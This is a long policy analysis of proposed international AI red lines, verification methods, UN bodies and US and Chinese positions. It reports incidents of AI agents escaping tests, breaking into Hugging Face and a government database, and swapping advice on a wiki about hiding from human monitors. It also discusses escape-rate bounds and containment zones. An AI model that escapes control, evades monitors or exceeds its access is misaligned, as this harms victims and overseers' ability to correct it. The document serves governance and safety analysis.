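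| Verifier | An independent body holds a copy of the test logs and accepts reports from victims. |
| Consequence | The developer stops every copy of the system until the verifier is satisfied that it has fixed the problem. |

The German programming wiki is a harder case. Anyone could edit it, so OpenAI's agents arguably had the owner's permission, but they used the wiki to share advice on hiding from human monitors. If the rule forbade all unapproved contact with the outside world, it would also cover an agent that looked up a software manual online, which few people would call an intolerable danger.

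Another problem with the draft rule is that a violation might show only that a person had set up the test badly, not that the AI was "too powerful", as Türk put it. In the Irregular incidents, models broke into real companies after someone had left internet access open to them. The rule covers these incidents because it is based on what happened to the victims, but a weak model can also get out of a badly built test environment.

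Proving in advance that a model will not escape is harder still. If a model fails to escape in 1,000 test attempts, its true escape rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, based on a standard rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an escape. At that rate, 30,000 agents would produce about 90 escapes, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model behaves the same way outside the test, but the July agents worked together, and newer models often recognise tests.

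The article on the OECD's site concludes that developers of many current systems "probably" cannot prove that their models will stay within a red line. It would still make them meet that standard, as nuclear operators must, even if they had to redesign their systems. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also puts the burden of proof on developers. Governments that took this literally would have to stop much of today's frontier development. Accepting weaker evidence would mean tolerating some risk of escape, making the red line more like an ordinary safety standard.

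Like a badly designed reporting duty, the rule could also discourage testing. A second barrier, enclosing a monitored outer zone, would help. If an agent got past the inner barrier into this zone, the developer would have to report it but would face no penalty. Only an agent that left the outer zone would cross the red line. Developers could then test, without endangering anyone else, whether their models try to escape.

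The scientists' first joint statement, described in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, called for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed a red line, "including all copies". OpenAI could shut down agents on its own computers, but nobody could shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

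### How states could check each other

Rival governments would need some way to check that each was enforcing a red line. Researchers have proposed several:

- Each state declares its large data centres. Others compare the list with satellite images and signs of heavy electricity use, because it is hard to hide a building full of AI chips.
- A registry follows advanced chips from the factory to the data centre. If a country has bought many more chips than its declared centres hold, it may have a secret one.
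- Inspectors visit data centres and examine records of what the chips have been doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare a sample of snapshots with the developer's account of the training run.
- Countries run the same safety tests on their models and share the results. This needs the least new equipment, but a state could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, and hacking tests might teach a rival new techniques.

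Data centre declarations and chip registries show where a country can train large models, so they could help verify a limit on training. They would not detect an escape, so a rule about escapes would depend on logs, inspections and reports from victims. Counting chips would reveal even less about mass surveillance, because a police force can run facial recognition on fairly modest computers. Courts, journalists and former employees are more likely to expose such surveillance.

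Declarations, satellite images and outside testing are feasible with existing technology. The Future Society found strong agreement among its participants on compulsory independent testing before deployment, and on cryptographic commitments. A developer makes such a commitment by publishing a digital fingerprint of its training records. If it later alters the records, they will no longer match the fingerprint. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

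The more ambitious verification methods are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower protections. It concludes that states could eventually use these to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested. An agreement that relied on declarations and outside testers could therefore start much sooner than one that relied on monitoring built into chips.

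### Why supply chain countries matter

Türk did not explain why he included countries in AI's supply chains, but the most likely reason is that very few countries can make the hardware. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. These places have few frontier developers, but they could count chips where they are made and refuse to sell to a country that rejected inspections. IDAIS proposed a similar penalty in 2024, under which a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its AI rules.

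Countries in the AI supply chain are already cooperating for a different purpose. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). China would have good reason to doubt that a chip registry run by the same countries was neutral. It also makes its own AI chips, which a registry would miss unless China declared them. Taiwan is not a UN member, so a UN treaty would need a special arrangement to include it.

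### Autonomous weapons as a test case

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. These talks are a useful test of whether states can agree on a red line for AI, because the basic idea is easy to understand, the UN's leaders support it, and autonomous weapons may already have killed people.

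When Türk called for a ban in his September speech, he said he was "horrified by reports" that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and added that Ukraine had reportedly field-tested such weapons too. He cited reports, not an investigation by his office. Autonomy is hard to prove after an attack because wreckage may contain targeting software without showing whether a person approved the target.

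A treaty would face the same problem. Many proposals require "meaningful human control", but an officer with two seconds to approve each target has only nominal control. The Future Society's participants expected it would always be hard to tell real human judgement from such "rubber-stamping".

In 2023 Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked countries to establish bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the appeal on 24 August 2026 and warned that the world was "dangerously close" to a future in which these weapons could target people, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World must rein in autonomous weapons*. On 13 November Türk again called for binding rules, according to *BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk, otonom silahlara acil bağlayıcı kural istedi* (2026) on the Turkish news site Haberler.

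The convention's review conference opened in Geneva three days later. Guterres was still asking states to "move towards negotiating" a binding instrument, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*. Even if the conference had agreed to begin negotiations, a treaty by the end of the year was unrealistic. Members of the convention decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a ban. Later that month the US government said that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in any military decision made by AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

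Governments have discussed the dangers of autonomous weapons for twelve years. The main obstacle to a ban now is that some of them expect the weapons to give them a military advantage and cannot be sure that an enemy would obey a ban. Both problems also apply to frontier AI.

Willing countries could agree on red lines without the others. In 1997, governments frustrated by the Geneva talks on landmines negotiated a ban outside them, and the Global Call cites that ban as proof that middle powers can make binding rules. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because they fear Russia. A similar treaty on frontier AI would not bind most leading developers unless its members used their control of the chip supply.

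### Objections to red lines

Critics can fairly call many proposed red lines vague, and the World Economic Forum admits this about some of its own examples. Whether an answer about chemistry counts as advice on weapons depends partly on what the user already knows, and the legal meaning of discrimination varies between countries. Power-seeking is even harder to define, since an agent that asks for more computing time to finish a job is gaining a little power. Governments could begin with identifiable events, such as a model copying itself to another computer, and clarify the rest case by case. But a first treaty would then probably omit power-seeking, which is central to fears of losing control of AI.

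Countries may also cheat. The Global Call presents the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals could cooperate during the Cold War. The Soviet Union helped create that treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to find it. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and a better record, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Verification can be worthwhile even if it misses some violations, as long as it makes large ones risky. This is easier to do for a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips than for a stolen model running on a few servers.

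Rules can also go out of date, especially limits based on computing power. Limits on behaviour, such as a ban on breaking into computer systems, last longer because they apply however little computing power a model needs. Where a treaty does need numbers, it could copy the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members can tighten limits on chemicals they already control without ratifying a new treaty. Members of an AI treaty would have to make such changes within months.

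Another worry is that red lines would protect the leading companies, which can best afford the tests. Pachocki's signing of the Global Call may add to this suspicion. But a ban on capabilities that only the most advanced models have would affect the leaders first, and a start-up with a much weaker model should have little to prove. The Future Society's participants discussed a system in which governments set the acceptable level of risk and license private organisations to check models against it. This could spread expertise beyond the largest developers. However, certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis.

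Countries can become entrenched too, as under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to the rest. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at an AI safety summit there in November that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). By that principle, a red line that forbids the same thing to everyone is easier to defend than a rule about who may own powerful models.

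### The end-of-2026 deadline

Governments are not on course to meet the Global Call's deadline. The campaign had hoped that by the end of the year either the General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming specific red lines and inviting negotiations, or willing governments would issue a joint statement launching treaty talks. Either step would only have started the process, not produced the working agreement that the call demanded.

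The earlier steps in the campaign's plan also went badly. It wanted to build on the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary commitments from the G7 group of rich democracies, but the leaders' texts from the G7 summit in June did not mention it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The campaign also wanted July's Global Dialogue in Geneva to produce a list of clear, verifiable red lines, but at the meeting on 8 July, participants were still pressing for red lines that governments could agree on.

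By November, Guterres had a later deadline in mind. At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November, he urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, Xinhua reported. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) described this as a call to begin discussions. A framework might contain red lines, but it could also consist of shared tests and incident reports. Guterres' successor will have to pursue it. Days before the summit closed, the American president had rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

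Political interest has grown much faster than agreement. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week of speeches in 2026, compared with three in 2017. The campaign had allowed only 15 months for an agreement with working enforcement, while diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention.

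The Future Society's participants had broadly favoured smaller steps over waiting for a treaty. They suggested model laws that countries could adapt, cooperation between existing regulators, and conditions on what governments buy. A health ministry, for example, could refuse to buy an AI model from any developer that would not let outsiders check its test logs.

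## The UN's own bodies on AI

Governments that want international red lines, or a shared duty to report AI incidents, could negotiate them in several parts of the UN. Most UN bodies that discuss frontier AI cannot make binding rules about it. The Security Council can, but the United States and China each have a veto.

| Body | What it can do about AI | Where it could help Türk |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Assess evidence | Showing what a red line should cover |
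| Global Dialogue | Talk | A common format for incident reports |
| General Assembly | Recommend, create new UN bodies, open treaty talks | Red lines and an oversight body |
| Security Council | Bind every state, unless a permanent member vetoes | Any demand it accepts as a matter of international security |
| Human Rights Council | Recommend and investigate | Human rights due diligence |

### The Scientific Panel

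The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue, and it limited both to non-military AI. The Panel has 40 members, including one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. Bengio, who is Canadian, is the co-chair from a developed country. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives, but governments made the final decision on who joined. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

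The Panel's main task is to write an annual summary of existing research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members may tell governments how often agents escape from tests, for example, but may not recommend banning the models concerned. People often compare the Panel to the UN's climate panel, which takes five to seven years over a full assessment. The annual schedule matters because an AI report that took that long would be out of date by the time it was published.

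The Panel published a preliminary report in June 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue. Besides warning of catastrophic harm, its members wrote that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", as Johnson reported. They also found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI worldwide, most of them voluntary and run by companies, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). That finding supports Türk's complaint about self-regulation. The Panel also reported that the world lacks robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents, which is more awkward for Türk because governments can't verify much without good tests.

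*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the Panel published a brief in September on how the agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack, about two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for it. That was fast for a UN body. But the Panel works from existing research and has no right to demand a developer's logs. It could not be the independent verifier Türk asked for unless the Assembly gave it new powers and a much larger staff.

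### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, bringing together governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The meeting ended four days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident that dominated the debate by September.

Guterres said that the world's institutions "are not ready for machines that decide". L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) reported that he asked for common methods to assess and verify AI's risks. He also proposed a Child Safety Pledge, under which no company would release a system accessible to children without child-specific testing and independent oversight. The pledge resembles the independent verification that Türk later requested, but it would cover only children's safety and would be a promise rather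 than a law.

According to Chatham House, the meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues". The UN would link existing efforts to govern AI and help smaller coalitions of countries work on shared problems, without creating a regulator above governments. Chatham House compares the idea to the climate panel, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the World Health Organization. The comparison is too favourable, because the aviation and health bodies impose duties on countries. Countries must follow international aviation standards or formally notify the organisation that they do not. They must also notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. A similar duty for AI would give Türk much of what he wants on incident reporting, but the Dialogue of Dialogues does not include one.

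Costa Rica made a more practical suggestion, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would keep their own laws but agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in several languages. This could help with one of Türk's demands fairly soon. The EU and the American states use different definitions and deadlines, and a common format would help officials in one country understand a report filed in another. They would still need permission to see it, because most of these reports are confidential.

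The Dialogue is only a forum for discussion, and Chatham House accepts that it cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. It next meets in New York in May 2027, after Guterres has been replaced as Secretary-General. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it less attention and fewer staff.

### The General Assembly's high-level week

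AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements that national leaders gave at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A later UN count put the number at 135. Days before the session opened, Guterres had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", so Türk was no longer the only senior UN official using the word "existential" about AI. Guterres was using it loosely, as Türk sometimes does, since inequality will not wipe out humanity.

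On 22 September Guterres compared AI to nuclear weapons, telling the Assembly that Cold War rivals had recognised the need to manage a shared existential risk and that AI called for a response on the same level, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). He proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Countries that have the technology would bear more of the responsibility, which is close to Türk's view that the states hosting the leading companies have a particular obligation. Guterres asked the countries with the technology for dialogue, transparency and steps to build trust.

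The nuclear comparison is useful because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their arsenals without trusting each other. Each had its own reasons to avoid a nuclear war. But both governments accepted that such a war could destroy them, whereas Trump had called the fear of extinction from AI a hoax eight days before Guterres spoke. Governments also owned the missiles they were negotiating over, while private companies own most frontier models, so an AI treaty would work only if governments were willing to regulate those companies.

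The Secretary-General can propose such a framework but cannot create it. The General Assembly could set up a new body or open treaty talks, even if the most powerful states objected. Its resolutions on AI would still be recommendations, and a treaty would bind only the countries that joined.

A smaller group of about twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, had already gone further on 21 September by calling for a global body to oversee AI. Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the United States did not join and that the call echoed a proposal by Anthropic. The resemblance may make the idea easier for companies to accept, but it will not reassure critics who suspect Anthropic of trying to design its own regulator.

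Twenty states could set up a body by treaty and agree on rules among themselves, though they could not bind the rest of the world. For example, they could bar companies from selling AI models that the body had not tested. This would put some pressure on developers that want German and Canadian customers. It would have less effect on models that a company is still testing in California, and the attack on Hugging Face came from such a test.

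France's president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed a different kind of coalition, in which countries would pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, so that none would have to be a "vassal" of the great powers. He wanted to give more countries access to frontier AI, whereas the twenty wanted to oversee it. A country could support both plans, but they would conflict if the overseers decided that some models were too dangerous to share.

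### The Security Council

The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, and it has used this power to make general rules before. In 2004, its 15 members unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to make its AI developers report serious incidents, though any of the five permanent members could veto it.

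Britain organised the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States organised a second in December 2024. South Korea planned another for September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting that France called on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The French foreign minister chaired it.

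The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed four speakers to open the session: Bengio, Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the co-founder of Hugging Face. The company whose agents had carried out the July attack and the company they had attacked therefore addressed the same meeting. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three of them:

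- Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that no member could contain them alone.
- Amodei said that AI, if people manage it poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole".
- Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and asked for cooperation between governments.

Altman's point was similar to Türk's objection to letting companies decide which risks the world must accept. Amodei, whose company builds AI, gave a warning about as strong as Türk's.

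Chinese developers were due to take part too. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Reuters report that DeepSeek would speak. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Moonshot was also expected. BNN Bloomberg listed executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face among the briefers.

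France argued that AI belonged on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get. That argument fits resolution 1540 well, but the argument is mainly about people misusing AI. Loss of control is further from the Council's usual work, because there may be no hostile state or armed group behind it. A break-in by an AI agent can still cause trouble between countries. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

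The White House's science adviser told the same meeting that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, so the United States would probably veto binding rules for now. The Council was still hearing evidence in November, when a Microsoft executive told it that attackers typically needed less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered security weakness into a working attack, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

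### The Human Rights Council's resolution

The Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI on 6 October, the day before the session Türk had opened ended. The resolution, *Implications of artificial intelligence for the promotion and protection of human rights*, passed by consensus, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026). Bangladesh led the group of countries behind it, which also included Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal.

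In *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, a review of the session for the International Commission of Jurists, Velez (2026) called the resolution the Council's first specifically about AI and human rights. The Council had already dealt with AI in broader resolutions on new technology. In one from 2023, it called for more transparency about AI and for developers to use data in line with human rights law. China and India dissociated themselves from the 2023 resolution but did not ask for a vote, according to Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*.

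The new resolution is mostly about fairness. According to Velez, its sponsors insisted that technical capacity must not be concentrated among a few actors. In a joint statement published by the International Service for Human Rights (2026), civil society groups welcomed the Council's recognition that AI affects economic, social and cultural rights and can damage the environment. They also noted the Council's acknowledgement that countries have adopted AI unevenly and that few people hold the wealth it creates. They regretted that the text did too little about surveillance, freedom of assembly and the risks to communities that have long faced discrimination.

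None of these accounts mentions red lines, incident reporting or independent verification. The omission is weak evidence of a snub to Türk, because Bangladesh's diplomats had presented the draft in August. By the time he spoke on 7 September, its sponsors had settled on a subject close to that of his February speech about billionaires and unequal access. They still had four weeks to add something about loss of control, but a late and disputed addition could have lost them the consensus.

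The Council may also have reached consensus partly because the resolution requires little of any government. A ban on some kinds of AI surveillance, for example, would have forced several members to either oppose the text or change their police practices.

The resolution was one of 37 that the Council adopted at the session, nine of them about particular countries. The Swiss government nevertheless described the session as focused on AI, in a notice quoted in *The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026). Switzerland had led a coalition behind two resolutions on transitional justice, which is how societies deal with past atrocities, and it thought AI could make a major difference there. It did not say how, but an obvious use would be helping investigators sort through thousands of hours of video from a war.

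### Whether the UN is too slow

Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House called the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue a "symbolic triumph" but expected the new bodies to be "mostly powerless", Radio Rebelde reported. She doubted that the UN could keep up with AI.

The timetable supports her. Guterres first called for controls on AI in 2017. The Dialogue that grew out of the UN's work first met nine years later, and its next meeting is ten months after that. In September Amodei feared that a far more dangerous swarm of agents might be possible within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. If that estimate is right, governments may have one more meeting of the Dialogue before then, or none.

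The UN can move quickly when governments want it to. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered every state to cut off money to terrorists. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted to start talks on banning nuclear weapons, and governments adopted a treaty the following July.

Both precedents have drawbacks. The Security Council acted after a disaster, but Türk urges haste mainly because the worst AI disaster might be irreversible. The General Assembly moved quickly partly because the nuclear powers stayed away, and none of them has joined the treaty. A quick AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness.

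The UN could still do some useful work before the great powers agree. The Panel can describe new incidents within weeks, and officials can agree on a common format for incident reports without deciding whether superintelligence is dangerous. Both would save time if a serious accident made governments willing to act.

### Whether the bodies duplicate each other

The Panel found that AI governance is fragmented, and its own work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs and which covers much of the same evidence. But the two have different audiences. The safety report is mainly a technical survey, while the Panel answers to the General Assembly, where countries without an AI industry have the same vote as the United States. A government that distrusts a report written mostly for rich countries may listen to the Panel.

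Governments openly disputed the issue of duplication on 25 November in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. Russia had introduced a draft resolution confirming the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can serve development. It also covered support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, so fewer than half of UN members voted for it. The full Assembly votes on such drafts afterwards.

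EconoTimes reported several objections. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia denied that the draft created duplicate processes. Mexico voted in favour but asked other countries to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue.

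In March 2024, by contrast, the Assembly adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote and with the backing of more than 120 other countries (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The later vote was partly about who had written the text. Many governments that opposed it, including those of Germany and Canada, want more international oversight of AI and would presumably have supported some of its contents if another country had drafted it.

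A single UN agency for AI would reduce the overlap, but it would also give opponents a single body to target and a single budget to cut. Separate bodies are harder to block all at once. In autumn 2026, for example, the Human Rights Council agreed on a text seven weeks before the Second Committee split over another. The overlap mainly hurts small countries, whose few diplomats cannot follow every meeting. Linking the existing processes, as the Dialogue of Dialogues would, could help these countries if it replaced some meetings, but it would make the problem worse if it only added more.

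### What developing countries want

Many developing countries have a different first priority from Türk's. "For the countries of the Global South," AI is "first and foremost a development issue", according to the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries' governments, asked for control over national data that companies use to train AI, money for infrastructure through a proposed Global Fund, and compulsory sharing of knowledge and technology.

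These requests respond to a large imbalance. American language models received about 93% of visits to the leading models' websites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%, according to figures quoted in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026). At the first Global Dialogue, Guterres described public support for AI in developing countries as "a rounding error" next to private investment.

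Critics of red lines can reasonably ask why a country that has gained little from AI should help to restrict it. Two of the South Centre's requests could also conflict with strict limits:

- It wants governments to promote open-source AI, which lets people adapt a model to local languages and avoid depending on one supplier. But nobody can recall a downloadable model that turns out to be dangerous.
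- It wants national rules to be compatible, not uniform, so that each country can experiment. A red line has to be uniform, at least on the point it forbids, or developers could move to wherever the rule does not apply.

The South Centre also wants developing countries to have a substantive part in setting safety standards and the ability to "test, evaluate and verify" AI systems themselves. The civil society networks that Lean reports on go further than Türk in some ways. They want a binding treaty on companies' human rights abuses and a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, spyware and autonomous weapons. They also want developers to follow the precautionary principle, taking care before harm is proven.

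The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a possible model for combining access with limits. Most of its members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could offer computing power, training and vetted models to countries that accept red lines and outside checks. Guterres has said he would urge the Assembly to set up a Global Fund for AI, which could pay for part of this. Poorer countries would want to see the money first, since many of them think the nuclear powers never kept their side of the treaty, which included a promise to pursue disarmament.

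Some governments struggle even to attend the talks. Zambia abstained in the November vote because nobody had secured the resources for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. Funding their delegates would cost far less than a Global Fund, and richer countries could easily do it before the meeting in May.

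## How the United States and China responded

Türk asked the United States and China to "align their approaches" to frontier AI. International rules would achieve little without the two countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN Scientific Panel figures quoted by Brookings.

Trump and Xi stated their governments' positions in the weeks after the letter, but neither was replying to Türk. Trump addressed the General Assembly on 22 September, and Xi spoke beside him at the White House two days later. Türk may have received private responses, since governments often answer UN officials that way. The United States had disengaged from the Human Rights Council, where its diplomats might otherwise have answered his speech.

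Trump rejected international control of AI outright, while Xi supported cooperation in general terms. Their officials had begun to discuss AI incidents with each other.

### From Kratsios to the General Assembly

The United States used to join international agreements on AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists several, including the 2019 principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The OECD principles date from Trump's first term.

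The second Trump administration changed course. Early in 2025 it declined to sign a non-binding declaration at an AI summit in Paris. On 24 September that year Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS took him to be sceptical of voluntary international agreements too. Kratsios also dismissed existential risk, the subject of Türk's main warning a year later, as an "ideological fixation".

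Even then, the administration accepted some international checks. A day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would develop an AI system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and said the UN could play a "constructive" role, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The plan did not include oversight of AI itself, but Trump was at least acknowledging that a ban needs verification.

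The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said at the time that people had misread American scepticism and that there was room for US leadership. His view became harder to believe in February 2026, when Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

In June the administration offered other countries an alternative, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. It presented the text at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who introduced the declaration, wanted governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. He recommended that countries pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to new breakthroughs, rather than try to build the entire supply chain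 at home. At the same event Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, spoke of the need to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and in China's new cooperation body, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

Landau said that more than 20 countries supported the initiative, and Brookings later counted 34 signatories besides the United States. Some countries worked with both the United States and the UN. Germany and Costa Rica joined Pax Silica in June. A few weeks later, Costa Rica proposed compatible incident reports at the UN's Global Dialogue, and in September Germany and other countries called for a global oversight body.

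Trump's domestic policy was also voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can give the federal government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing and does not mention testing. A separate federal centre has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements are the closest the federal government comes to the verification Türk wanted, but they depend on the companies' consent.

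In his 22 September speech, Trump rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not hold back "something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that the United States would instead watch AI through the Department of Justice. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reported him as saying that the people who had warned about global warming were "now saying that AI is going to kill us all". Two days after the speech, he posted, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

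The Justice Department can prosecute someone who uses AI to commit fraud or break into computers, but prosecution is less suited to the danger Türk described. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Prosecutors also usually act after the harm is done, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

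The department also enforces antitrust law, and it could do more in that role. If AI companies wanted to slow down together, it could tell them in advance that it did not plan to sue. Trump opposes a slowdown, so this is unlikely while he is president.

On 29 September Trump announced the voluntary White House Accord, which he had signed with a large group of AI company leaders, according to Daily Sabah's *Top tech CEOs agree to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

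### The case against global rules

IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026) reported that Trump told the General Assembly, "There is no global government." The serious argument behind this is that American voters could not remove the people running an international body that could stop an AI model, even though its decision would greatly affect American jobs, medicine and defence. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised the 2025 speech for its message to the UN that the organisation would not dictate American policy.

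The administration also distrusts the people who would write the rules. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that China has growing influence over them. The administration has some reason to worry. The UN convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, began as a Russian proposal, and human rights groups warned that governments could use it to pursue their critics abroad. Negotiations on rogue AI could similarly lead to rules on what chatbots may say about governments.

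Innovation is another reason. Landau said that companies, not governments, had built the most advanced technology in the United States. Rules that need the agreement of some 190 governments would also be slow to write and correct. If one country adopts a bad rule, others can see the damage and avoid copying it, but a bad global rule would hold every country back.

On 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, Trump said that "negative forces" were raising concerns about "things that won't happen" and that the United States had to keep its lead, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. If the United States and China accepted an equal limit, the leader would give up more. The United States might also find it harder to cheat, because it has a free press, independent courts and employees who talk to journalists. An American president could therefore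 reasonably fear signing an agreement that only the United States would keep.

Most of these arguments are against a global regulator, which the three measures Türk wanted from host states don't require. Congress could require incident reports, verification and human rights due diligence, and American courts could enforce them. Believing that American voters should decide how to govern AI is no reason to oppose these requirements. The objections are stronger against red lines, which require an agreement with other countries, but the United States has accepted such agreements before, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspections.

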